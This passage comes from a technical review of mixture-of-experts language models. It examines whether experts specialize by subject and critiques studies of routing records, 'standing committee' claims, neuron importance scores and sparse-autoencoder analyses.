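The categories are also a problem because these studies mostly compared sources of text, and scientific papers differ from web pages in vocabulary, notation and layout as well as in subject. In the seventh layer of the OLMoE model, code and scientific papers often activated the same experts. One of these, expert 4, favored tokens such as "sq", "YR" and "GHz", so *OLMoE* suggests that it specializes in measurements. Someone who saw only the record by source could easily have called it a science expert. Other experts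 in that layer favored religious words, family members or place names, which are themes much narrower than a subject. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) found that experts in six models favored particular parts of speech.

Neighboring tokens also tend to share experts. In Mixtral's middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top expert 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the source of the text, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. A few long texts on an unusual topic can make an expert look specialized, so a reliable record needs many separate texts as well as many tokens.

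Some disagreement remains. Lasy and colleagues studied newer models using the Pile, a text collection that Mixtral's developers also used, and found that routing across its sources stayed close to what one would expect from each source's size.

### Whether a word's meaning affects its routing

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing depends on a word's meaning as well as its identity. They compared 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others (people carry camping gear, but sound carries over water). If routing depended only on token identity, both kinds of pair would share the same number of experts. A second test replaced one word in a sentence, for example changing "glorious" to "splendid" or to "notable".

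The models select different numbers of experts, so Olson and colleagues corrected for chance. If two tokens share *o* of their *k* selected experts in a layer with *N* experts, then:

corrected overlap = (*o*/*k* − *k*/*N*) / (1 − *k*/*N*)

Two random selections of *k* experts from *N* share a fraction *k*/*N* of their experts on average, so the corrected overlap is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical selections. In a layer that selects 8 of 256 experts, two selections that share 4 experts have a corrected overlap of about 0.48.

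In all six models and both tests, tokens shared more experts when their meanings matched. The effect was small, a few hundredths on average, and was usually largest in the middle layers. Uses of a word in two different senses still shared far more experts than chance would predict. The prompts may have exaggerated the effect, because they asked the model to define the word in its context, which makes meaning unusually prominent. Meaning influences routing, but two prompts with the same word and the same wording around it will mostly use the same experts whatever the word means.

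Single examples can make specialization look more dramatic. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the routing of "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" in an experimental model with 1,024 experts per layer. The routing overlapped by only 14% to 33%. The paper concludes that routing is "genuinely semantic", but one pair of phrases can't support such a general claim.

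Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in gpt-oss-20b, using the word "apple" in everyday and coding contexts and a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. The contexts shared most of their experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. We should expect this if routing follows hidden states, because a token's hidden state starts out close to a representation of the token alone and absorbs more context with depth. Wang and colleagues suspect that *OpenMoE* found routing by token identity because its model had too little training. In another test, they shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 texts. The routers' highest probabilities fell even though the vocabulary was unchanged, so routers respond to more than which tokens are present.

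Records of one layer at a time may also miss some structure. Ye and colleagues found that individual experts handle mixed content, but tokens that take the same path through the experts of several layers tend to have similar functions, even across languages. A colon, for example, can take different paths in different contexts. If that is right, a simple label may fit a path through many layers even when no simple label fits any of the experts along it.

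### Comparing whole texts

Subject specialization concerns whole texts more than single words. Wang and colleagues compared 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical texts in pairs at the middle layer of each of five models. For each pair, they calculated two cosine similarities, one between the texts' average hidden states and one between their counts of how often each expert was active.

Texts with similar hidden states used similar experts in all five models. A web text and a mathematical text generally had less similar hidden states than two texts from the same collection. Wang and colleagues offer this as a simple explanation for the specialists that earlier reports had found. In some models, though, texts with dissimilar hidden states could still use mostly the same experts.

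The result fits the geometric account, as we would expect from Proposition 1. However, it doesn't show which property separates the two collections. Mathematical web pages contain formulas, symbols and numbered steps, and a router could distinguish them from ordinary pages by these features alone.

### The same problem solved by different models

In their next experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the subject fixed. They collected 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and fed the solutions to three MoE models. Each comparison is therefore of how one MoE processes two texts, and the models that wrote the texts need not contain experts.

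For each text, they found the smallest set of experts that together handled 80% of the processing. They then measured the overlap between two texts' sets, again as a share of the experts in either set. For example, if both sets contain 16 experts, an overlap of 60% means they share 12.

When different models solved the same problem, the experts used for their solutions overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model solved different problems, and much higher when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing which model wrote a solution can alter expert use as much as changing the problem.

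The paper's abstract puts this more strongly, describing the overlap for the same question as no higher than for "entirely different questions". But the different questions had the same author, and no comparison changed both the author and the problem. If pairs that differed in both overlapped by 40%, sharing a problem would raise the overlap by 20 points, and so would sharing an author. If they overlapped by 60%, sharing only the problem would add nothing. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much sharing a problem affects the overlap.

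It is unclear how much the sets of experts used for unrelated texts would overlap. The experts that handle 80% of the processing may make up most of the layer. If each set held 20 of 32 experts, two random sets would share about 45% of the experts found in either one.

Writing style is a likely reason that authorship affects routing. Models differ in how they lay out equations, how often they check their work and which stock phrases they use, and these differences change the tokens the MoE receives. The experiment is not evidence against a mathematics expert, because every text in it is competition mathematics. It is better evidence against narrower specialization, such as a set of experts that handles a particular problem regardless of how a model writes the solution.

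### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A routing record also depends on which part of a conversation it covers. When Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini paired prompts, the routing sometimes diverged only once the model began to answer. Some pairs asked about different concepts in the same style, others asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the rest asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages.

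Wang and colleagues plot only three pairs, so we don't know how often routing diverges, but it is easy to see why it can. Changing "in English" to "in Chinese" alters only one of the prompt's many words but almost every token in the answer. That word matters most, yet it has little effect on a count of experts over the whole prompt.

In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for two unrelated prompts, a difficult 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token passage on the history of Wimbledon. To see how widespread this overlap was, Wang and colleagues found the 12 experts (out of 32) that the model used most in each of the last layers when processing a single handwritten paragraph, and deleted the other 20. When they did this in the last two layers, the model's prediction loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when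 they included the answers, so a developer who tested only on prompts would have wrongly judged the deleted experts nearly useless.

The likely cause is that gpt-oss-20b starts its answers with much the same phrase, such as "We need to", whatever the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden states in the last layers converge as the model prepares this opening. Consistent with this, the effect weakened when they removed the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. They could push other models toward the effect by repeating each text up to 12 times, which strengthens the shared direction in the hidden states.

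*OLMoE* reports that routing in the model's later layers depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the token it had just read. So late-layer records of which experts "process biology" may partly reflect what the model tends to write next.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent claim against subject specialists. They argue that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the routing weight on every subject. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine areas, such as physics, humanities, and business and law.

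For each question, they recorded the router's weights at the last token of the prompt, then averaged the weights within each subject group. In each layer, they picked the *k* experts with the highest averages, where *k* is the number the model selects for each token (six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and eight in the others). The overlap between two subject groups' top experts averaged about 0.87 in all three models. With eight experts per group, this means most pairs of groups shared at least seven. Two random selections of 8 from 64 would usually share about one.

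An expert joined the committee if it ranked in the top *k* for at least eight of the nine subject groups and offered the best available trade-off between a high average rank and a consistent one. Committees had one to five members. The largest share of routing mass that any committee received was 70.5%, which went to four experts in the nineteenth layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest, based on a case study of tokens such as "Which" and "the", that the committee handles reasoning and grammar while other experts supply knowledge of particular subjects.

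### How much the committees dominate

According to the abstract, committees consistently hold most of the routing mass, but in the full tables they do so in 10 of 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none of 16 in OLMoE.

Even these shares are less impressive than they look. According to the appendix, the proportion of experts in use falls to 9% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost exactly 6 of 64 and 8 of 128. Softmax gives every expert some weight, so the calculation seems to discard all weight outside each group's top *k*. If so, four of six experts would hold two thirds of the remaining weight even if all six were weighted equally. The table makes this comparison for the layer with the largest committee share in each model.

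| Model and layer | Top experts counted (*k*) | Committee members | Share if the top *k* were equal | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 44.0% |

Committee members usually received somewhat more than an equal share, but in none of the 90 layers did they receive twice as much.

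The same arithmetic explains another of the paper's measures, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. If *k* of *N* experts split the weight equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *k*/*N*. That gives 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, close to the reported averages of 0.896, 0.921 and 0.947. Selecting 8 of 128 experts rather than 8 of 64 is enough to raise the coefficient, but Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret the increase across these models as a sign that larger pools of experts amplify the committee's dominance.

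Committee membership also depends heavily on *k*. When *k* changed from eight to six in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained. At 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

The remaining finding is that different subjects share most of their top experts. If this held throughout the text, it would still be a serious problem for the claim that experts specialize by subject.

### Why the last token is a special case

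The last token of an exam prompt is an unusual place to look for subject specialists, because the model's task there is to choose a letter whatever the subject. MMLU questions also share a format, and the last token itself is probably the same. Hidden states at that position, and therefore router scores, are likely to be similar across subjects. Averaging over all the questions in a subject group then removes much of the remaining variation. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that, in studies of this kind, shared experts may reflect the common syntax of the test questions.

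The OLMoE model appears in both literatures. When *OLMoE* counted all the tokens in each text, some experts were active much more often on text from particular sources. When Wang, Xu and colleagues looked at the last token of exam questions, nearly the same experts led in every subject. Both findings can be true of the same model. A fair test of whether the same committee of experts leads in every subject would record every token in the question and vary the format independently of the subject.

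Routing weights at the last token may still differ by subject, even where the top experts are nearly the same. The committee procedure first discards any subject group whose routing weights don't form a distinct cluster. The results cover all nine groups, so apparently all nine passed, although the paper doesn't give the threshold.

### What masking the committee shows

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested whether the committee matters. They masked it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, suppressing its members' routing weights and rescaling the others to compensate. Without masking, the model answered 39% of MMLU questions correctly. Masking cut this to 12%, 9% and 3% in the three layers highlighted in the main text, and accuracy ranged from 3% to 19% across all 11 layers they tested. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 33% and 38%.

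These are large effects for removing one to four experts from a single layer, and they show that the model depends on those experts in some way. But removing any expert that handles a large part of the processing might do similar damage. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare the results with masking random experts or experts outside the committee that handle as much of the processing.

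The pattern of errors also suggests that much of the damage from masking the committee in layer 26 could be to producing an answer in the required format, the one task common to all the prompts, rather than to reasoning. With the committee masked, the model answered 3% of the questions correctly and 59% wrongly, so it was right on only about 5% of those it answered. A model that could still produce valid letters but had lost the ability to reason should do better than that, since random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. Many of the "wrong" answers may have been malformed, or the masking may have pushed the model toward particular letters.

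### The committee on web text

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on C4, a collection of web text, to check whether the committee depends on the exam format. They used 1,000 texts in ten languages and reported results for 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Committees again had one to four members and received 12% to 66% of routing mass.

This shows that the procedure also finds small committees outside multiple-choice exams. It gives little evidence about subject specialization, because the texts were grouped by language. For example, German, Spanish, French and Portuguese were in one group, and English and Russian were in another.

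Most of the committee members differed between exam questions (MMLU) and web text (C4). Of the 28 committee places in the C4 results, only 8 went to experts that were also on the MMLU committee for the same layer. Random selection would give about one match, so some experts do seem to be generally important. But the change in membership is hard to reconcile with a single standing committee that serves every input. It fits better with the idea that each committee reflects what the texts in one dataset have in common.

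### When experts follow appearance

It is hard to see which property a router is using when the data is language. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, used drawings instead. They trained a small network on 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The network compressed each sketch into 32 numbers, and a router, which received no labels, chose an expert to redraw the sketch from them.

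The experts only partly matched the categories. With five experts, one specialized in snowflakes and another in pencils, but cats that looked like faces went to the same expert as faces, while other cats went elsewhere. With 23 experts, the router separated horizontal pencils from vertical and slanted ones. Sketches drawn in similar ways shared an expert.

Nikolic and colleagues also trained a router to follow the category labels, with one expert per label. Its reconstruction error was 16.6, compared with about 15.7 for the best unlabeled version. That version had seven experts instead of five, which may explain some of the advantage, but grouping by appearance evidently worked at least as well as grouping by label.

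They also report that a linear classifier could predict a sketch's expert from the 32 numbers with 93.4% accuracy, but its category with only 85.1%. This is weaker evidence that the experts found natural clusters, because the router chose the expert using those same 32 numbers and training rewarded it for making clear-cut choices. Its choices should therefore be easy to predict from the numbers.

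The network is tiny, and its router is a small neural network, whereas most language models use a single linear map. Even so, it illustrates how a label can be accurate for one expert and wrong for another. "Pencil expert" is a good name, but "face expert" is misleading because that expert also draws cats.

### What routing frequencies leave out

Even a perfect routing record shows only where tokens go, not how much each expert contributes to the output. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3 for a token, but B's output vector is ten times as long as A's. B then contributes about four times as much as A, despite its smaller weight.

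An expert's input does not determine its function. *The Expert Strikes Back* argues that experts specialize in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language used for most mathematics papers. Such an expert would receive many tokens from mathematical texts, so it would look like a mathematics expert in a routing record even if it contained no mathematical knowledge.

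Routing records can also miss subject specialization. Mixtral's experts receive nearly equal shares of every subject, but each expert contains 14,336 neurons. Some of those neurons could respond only to biology, and only measurements inside the expert could detect them.

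## What experts compute once a token reaches them

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee argue that experts are narrow specialists, based on the neurons and outputs of individual experts. Zhou and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter most for each kind of text, regardless of which expert they belong to. Their results are better evidence for subject specialization, but the neurons they found for a subject are scattered across many experts that also handle other subjects.

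### Can a single neuron detect a concept?

Herbst and colleagues first tested whether neurons inside experts represent concepts more cleanly than neurons in ordinary feed-forward blocks. They compared six MoE models with six dense models (models without experts) on 58 concepts, such as verbs, code comments and denominators in LaTeX. For each concept, they found the neuron whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a classifier on that neuron alone. They repeated this with up to 64 neurons.

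They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct (*p*) with the share of true cases detected (*r*):

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

In MoE models, one neuron often did nearly as well as many, while dense models usually needed several. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense relative that uses about seven times as many parameters per token, so size doesn't explain the difference. The advantage was larger in models that select a smaller share of their experts.

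However, each model's result for a concept is the score of its best component, and the MoE models have far more components. Herbst and colleagues probed 32 in OLMo-7B, one per layer, and 1,024 in OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. If scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 32 would exceed the average by about 0.10 and the best of 1,024 by about 0.16. The number of components also grows as routing gets sparser, from 256 in Mixtral to 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and this could account for part of the trend.

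Routing can also inflate the experts' scores. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, and they mention no rebalancing afterwards. Suppose 90% of an expert's tokens are denominators. A classifier that calls every token a denominator then gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Choosing the best expert for each concept would tend to pick such cases, and a distinction the router had already made would be attributed to the expert's neurons. A fairer comparison with dense models would divide each dense layer into as many neuron groups as there are experts and test each group on similarly filtered tokens.

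### Describing whole experts in words

Herbst and colleagues next described what each expert does. Since a large routing weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, they measured an expert's contribution to a token as its routing weight times the length of its output vector. For each expert, they collected the 40 extracts of 32 tokens with the highest peak contribution. A language model read 20 of them, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A language model then judged whether the description fitted each of ten remaining extracts and ten from other experts in the same layer.

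They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8, while always answering yes would score 0.67. But the 40 extracts come from a pool of about 62,500, and the average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight. A description can therefore be accurate for the cases where an expert contributes most and still miss most of what the expert does.

Some of the descriptions were wrong. The description of one Qwen3 expert, which scored 0.30, was about philosophical, legal or logical propositions, apparently because several extracts mentioned Socrates or Murphy's Law. When Herbst and colleagues examined the extracts themselves, they found that the expert responded to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic. Another expert's description, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", scored well. Yet the expert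 responded most to fragments such as "iy" and "az", and one of the extracts was a disclaimer for the website GuruFocus.com. Herbst and colleagues conclude that it detects spelling patterns.

To test whether the descriptions predict an expert's effect on the output, researchers wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts. One expert's description was about role-playing games, so one of its prompts was "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", with "mana" as the target word. The researchers then estimated how much each expert in the layer raised the target word's score. In most cases, the tested expert ranked first or at least among the top eight.

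A place in the top eight is weak evidence. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert with a positive contribution ranks in the top eight. The control is also weak. On prompts written for other experts, the expert under test was inactive 80% of the time, but an expert selected at the average rate would be inactive 87.5% of the time. The test shows that the descriptions predict when the router selects an expert. Only the cases where the expert ranked first suggest anything about its function, and those rankings use estimates of its contribution, since Herbst and colleagues didn't remove the expert to see what changed.

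### The specialization score

Herbst and colleagues also wanted a measure that doesn't depend on written descriptions. They used k-means to sort the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, based on the vectors that the model uses to score each possible next token (its output embeddings). For each expert, they computed the share *P*(*c*) of its tokens in each cluster *c*, and compared it with the average *Q*(*c*) over all experts in the layer. With *M* as the midpoint of *P* and *Q*, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

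score = ½ Σ *P*(*c*) log₂(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) log₂(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*))

Herbst and colleagues computed a routing score from the tokens an expert receives and a functional score from the tokens its output promotes. Each score is 0 when the expert matches the layer average and 1 when the expert and the average have no clusters in common. For example, if two clusters are equally common and an expert takes 90% of its tokens from one of them, it scores 0.15.

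An expert that receives few tokens will differ from the layer average by chance. Each expert's score was therefore corrected by subtracting the expected score of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer average. This correction is small for heavily used experts, at less than about 0.01 with 5,000 clusters and 125,000 tokens.

The table gives corrected scores for three OLMoE experts.

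| Expert | Routing score, 10 clusters | Routing score, 5,000 clusters | Functional score, 10 clusters | Functional score, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Spelling patterns in names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert receives many kinds of token but consistently promotes closing braces. In the late layers, functional scores were generally much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong support for the view that these experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

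This conclusion depends heavily on what the clusters are. They reflect the geometry of the output embeddings, and the broad ones don't correspond to subjects such as biology. Herbst and colleagues' example from the ten-cluster version contains word stems such as "analys", "synth" and "walked", and their example from the 50-cluster version contains three-digit numbers. Recognizable topics, such as economics, appear among their examples only at 1,000 clusters. A low score with ten clusters is therefore weak evidence about whether an expert specializes in biology.

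The score is also almost mathematically guaranteed to rise with the number of clusters. Merging clusters can never increase this divergence, so if every small cluster lay inside one large cluster, the score with 5,000 clusters would be at least as high as the score with ten. Separate runs of k-means don't produce perfectly nested clusters, but they probably come close.

The random baseline rules out only sampling noise. A router with random weights would also beat it, because such a router sends similar tokens to the same experts. An expert whose output always pointed in one arbitrary direction would promote the same few tokens every time and get a very high functional score, whether or not those tokens were useful. The case studies are therefore more persuasive than the scores. The LaTeX expert, for example, promotes closing braces where the text needs them.

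The routing score is also limited because it counts tokens without their context. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and" and "of", which gives it a low routing score. But its extracts come from discussions of games, and the hidden state of "and" in such a discussion reflects the topic. The router may therefore be selecting a well-defined region of hidden states that token counts can't detect. Herbst and colleagues reject the idea of broad subject specialists, but an expert that completes the vocabulary of role-playing games does specialize in a very narrow subject.

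### Finding the neurons that matter for a subject

Zhou and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a layer together, whichever expert they belonged to. A neuron affects the output more when its activation is large, when its expert has a large routing weight, and when the fixed vector it adds to the output is long. They combined these into one score for neuron *i* of expert *e* over a set of texts:

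importance = ‖*w*ᵢ‖ · √( Σ (*g*ₑ · *a*ᵢ)² )

Here *w*ᵢ is the vector the neuron adds, *a*ᵢ is its activation and *g*ₑ is the routing weight of its expert. The sum runs over all tokens the expert processes.

They applied this to six models and nine groups of text. Mathematics, medicine, everyday conversation and Chinese each had a multiple-choice group and a free-form group, while code had only free-form text. They split each group's 128 documents into halves and took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. The two halves of the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while two different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

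Vocabulary explains little of this difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every half of every group. Different groups then shared more neurons (48% in OLMoE, up from 24%), so the same tokens do use some of the same neurons across groups. But the gap between same-group and cross-group overlap was still 74% to 91% of its original size, so the neurons used for a token also depend on the kind of text around it.

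### Content counts for more than format

Format seemed earlier to matter a great deal, because quiz questions and free-form text on the same content share only 35% of their neurons. The full results of Zhou and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. The table averages over six models and four selection rates, from 1% to 12.5%. The figure for pairs that differ in both content and format is calculated from Zhou and colleagues' average over all pairs of groups.

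| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| Same content | 61% (free-form), 67% (multiple-choice) | 35% |
| Different content | 15% (free-form), 21% (multiple-choice) | 13% |

Changing the content reduces the overlap more than changing the format does. At the 6.25% selection rate, the two medical groups overlapped more than any other pair in five of the six models, at 41% to 52%. In OLMoE, the two Chinese groups overlapped most, at 61%. So a set of "medical neurons" identified from exam questions would still include many neurons that matter for medical text in general.

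The figures for the same content and format are probably too high as a measure of subject specialization, because both halves of a group come from the same datasets and so share house styles and stock phrases as well as a subject. The 35% figure may be too low, since the multiple-choice "mathematics" group includes general science questions. A cleaner experiment would compare separate datasets on the same subject in the same format.

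### How a subject's neurons are spread over experts

A subject's important neurons are concentrated in some experts but not confined to them. At the 6.25% rate, the top 10% of experts held between 42% (Qwen1.5-MoE) and 74% (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) of a group's selected neurons. This concentration alone could make two halves of a group overlap, so Zhou and colleagues built a null model that kept the number of selected neurons in each expert but drew the neurons at random. The observed overlap was higher than the null model's, at 66% compared with 38% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 58% compared with 18% in Qwen1.5-MoE. The two halves therefore share more of the same neurons within experts than the concentration explains.

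Zhou and colleagues then looked at neurons that ranked in the top 6.25% for exactly one group. They called an expert enriched for a group if the group's share of the expert's exclusive neurons was significantly larger than its share of all exclusive neurons in the layer. The first two columns of numbers show how many experts were enriched for the average group and how many of the group's exclusive neurons those experts held. The other columns show how well enrichment in one half of the texts matched the router's preferences in the other half.

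| Model | Enriched experts | Share of exclusive neurons | Correlation with routing | Correlation after adjusting for usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 0.64 | 0.20 |

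The shares of exclusive neurons are high partly by construction, because an expert counts as enriched only if it holds many of them. The correlations with routing are better evidence because they come from separate texts, but they are also partly built in. The importance score adds up contributions over tokens, so an expert that receives more medical tokens will tend to have higher-scoring neurons for medicine. To adjust for this, Zhou and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the number of tokens the expert had processed, which leaves a typical contribution per token. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.38, so much of the original correlation came from how often an expert is used, but not all of it. The difference between same-group and cross-group overlap was less affected by the adjustment, at 27 to 40 percentage points.

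Even the enriched experts are far from exclusive to their groups. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average group sent 40% of its traffic to its enriched experts, while other groups sent them 14% of theirs. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the figures were 27% and 23%, which is almost no preference.

This helps explain why routing records disagree. Suppose an expert has 1,000 neurons, of which 60 matter mainly for medicine and 60 mainly for code. It will receive both kinds of text and look like a generalist in a routing record, yet it contains specialized neurons for each. If another expert has 90 medical neurons and 20 for code, the router will probably send it medical text more often, and a sensitive record will show that preference. Neither expert is a medicine module, because removing either would also damage coding and would leave many medical neurons in the other.

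### Different functions for overlapping inputs

If experts divided the space of hidden states cleanly, we might be able to learn most of what there is to know about an expert from its region. In *Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization*, Liu (2026) measured experts' inputs and functions separately in Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE. To compare functions, Liu calculated each expert's average Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The average cosine similarity between two experts' Jacobians was 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly 0 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

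Liu compared the experts' inputs by finding the five directions along which each expert's weighted inputs varied most, then computing a distance between each pair of experts from the angles between their directions. The distance is 0 if the two sets of directions are identical and 3.51 if they are at right angles. Averages ranged from 2.1 to 2.7. Two experts would be roughly 2.5 apart if two or three of the five directions coincided and the others were at right angles. Liu concludes that experts apply different functions to overlapping inputs.

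The overlap is larger than chance would produce, because random sets of five directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be almost at right angles to each other. Some of it may come from the shared direction, because Liu multiplied each hidden state by its routing weight. This weight varies between tokens, which creates variation along whatever component the tokens have in common.

The evidence about the experts' functions is much weaker than it looks. A Jacobian in Mixtral has about 17 million entries, and two random matrices of that size have a cosine similarity of almost exactly 0, so two experts that had learned nothing would look just as "decorrelated". The small positive similarity in Mixtral is arguably more informative, since it fits the suspicion that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one block.

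In Liu's experiment with a small three-layer model, the average distance between experts' inputs was 2.46 when each token went to two of eight experts. When every token went to all eight with different weights, the distance fell to 0.48, and many experts' Jacobians became similar. Inputs overlap almost automatically when all experts receive every token, but that doesn't explain why the experts' functions also became similar, so sparse routing seems to help experts become different from one another.

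Prediction tests by Tian and colleagues suggested that experts with overlapping inputs are often not redundant. The team also measured what each selected expert adds to those ranked above it. They represented every expert by 128 directions fitted to its inputs, then took the part of a token's hidden state that the higher-ranked experts' directions left unexplained. In all 39 comparisons, the selected expert explained more of this remainder than the best unselected expert did. But this advantage was smaller than when they replaced the higher-ranked experts with others, because the router selects several experts that suit a token for similar reasons, and their directions explain much of the same part of its hidden state.

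Many of the lower-ranked experts improved the prediction, with diminishing returns, although they should have added little if geometry determined usefulness. In the last layer of OLMoE, adding the second-ranked expert reduced the prediction loss by 0.091, and adding the eighth reduced it by 0.003. In the same layer, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts together did more damage than replacing the top one. Tian and colleagues also trained small models in which each token used either one expert or two half-sized ones. The models with two had a lower loss in all three runs, by about 0.10. An investigator who treated overlapping inputs as a sign of redundancy would therefore delete experts that the model uses.

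### Features instead of neurons

Neurons may not be the right unit either, since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) applies one to the output of an MoE layer. Before its nonlinear step, the activation of a feature is the product of a fixed vector *v* with the layer's output, plus a constant *b*. The output is a weighted sum over experts, so the activation divides exactly between them:

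activation = *b* + Σ *g*ₑ · (*v* · Expertₑ(*h*))

Each term is one expert's contribution to the feature for one token. This avoids labeling every token in a medical paper as medical, and it measures what an expert adds to the output instead of how often the router selects it. By this measure, experts fall into broad domains that divide into largely distinct subfields with some local overlap. This is closer to real subject specialization than Herbst and colleagues would accept, though at a finer scale than "biology" or "code".

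*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* (ICML 2026) also uses sparse autoencoders. It introduces the Semantic Specialization Index, a single number that measures how much experts specialize by meaning. The index both rises and falls during training, and it doesn't keep rising as models improve. This makes it harder to share Herbst and colleagues' hope that future models will become transparent as their routing gets sparser.

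Both methods use sparse autoencoders, but these can find interpretable features even in untrained models, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which Herbst and colleagues cite. Interpretable features alone therefore don't show that experts have learned to specialize.

### Which findings count against a purely geometric account

The geometric account explains which tokens an expert receives. A stronger version would hold that an apparent specialist is only a region of hidden states, with no function of its own that matches the label. The case for that claim depends on what experts compute.

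Zhou and colleagues also tested whether routing alone produces the subject-specific neurons. For any one token, the routing weight is the same for every neuron in an expert. If subjects differed only in how heavily they used each expert, the neurons within an expert would rank in the same order of importance for every subject. For example, if an expert supplied 30 neurons to the mathematics set and 20 to the medical set, all 20 would be among the 30. With the same order for every subject, different subjects would share 29% to 49% of their top neurons. They actually shared 15% to 24%, so subjects rely on different neurons even within the same expert.

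This means routing can't be the whole explanation, but the geometry of the hidden states still could be. Hidden states from medical and mathematical texts point in different directions, so they would activate different neurons even in an expert with random weights. Running the trained model's hidden states through randomly initialized experts would show how much of the subject-specific pattern comes from the inputs.

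Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the strong version. The first is Tian and colleagues' evidence that overlapping experts often aren't redundant. The second is from Zhou and colleagues, who found many points in the early training of OLMoE and OpenMoE where neurons changed their order of importance while at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts. Neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints of OLMoE's initial training had a correlation of only 0.34. An expert's computation can therefore change while its routing load stays nearly the same, although changes in the hidden states may partly explain this.

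The geometric and functional accounts may also be compatible. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens that have similar features or tokens that need similar processing. A linear router can only use the hidden state, but the earlier layers that produce that state are trained together with the router. If the same operation would help two tokens, training could move their hidden states closer together along the directions that the router uses. The router would then send both tokens to the same expert because of their geometry, which training would have shaped to suit what the expert does.

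## What modularity scores measure, and what they show when there are no modules

Unlike the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons in an ordinary feed-forward block aren't divided into groups in advance, so a researcher who suspects that they form modules has to find the groups first. The usual method, which comes from network science, is to treat the neurons as a graph and search for the division into groups with the highest modularity score. Researchers then take a high score as evidence of modules, although graphs with no modules can also score very well.

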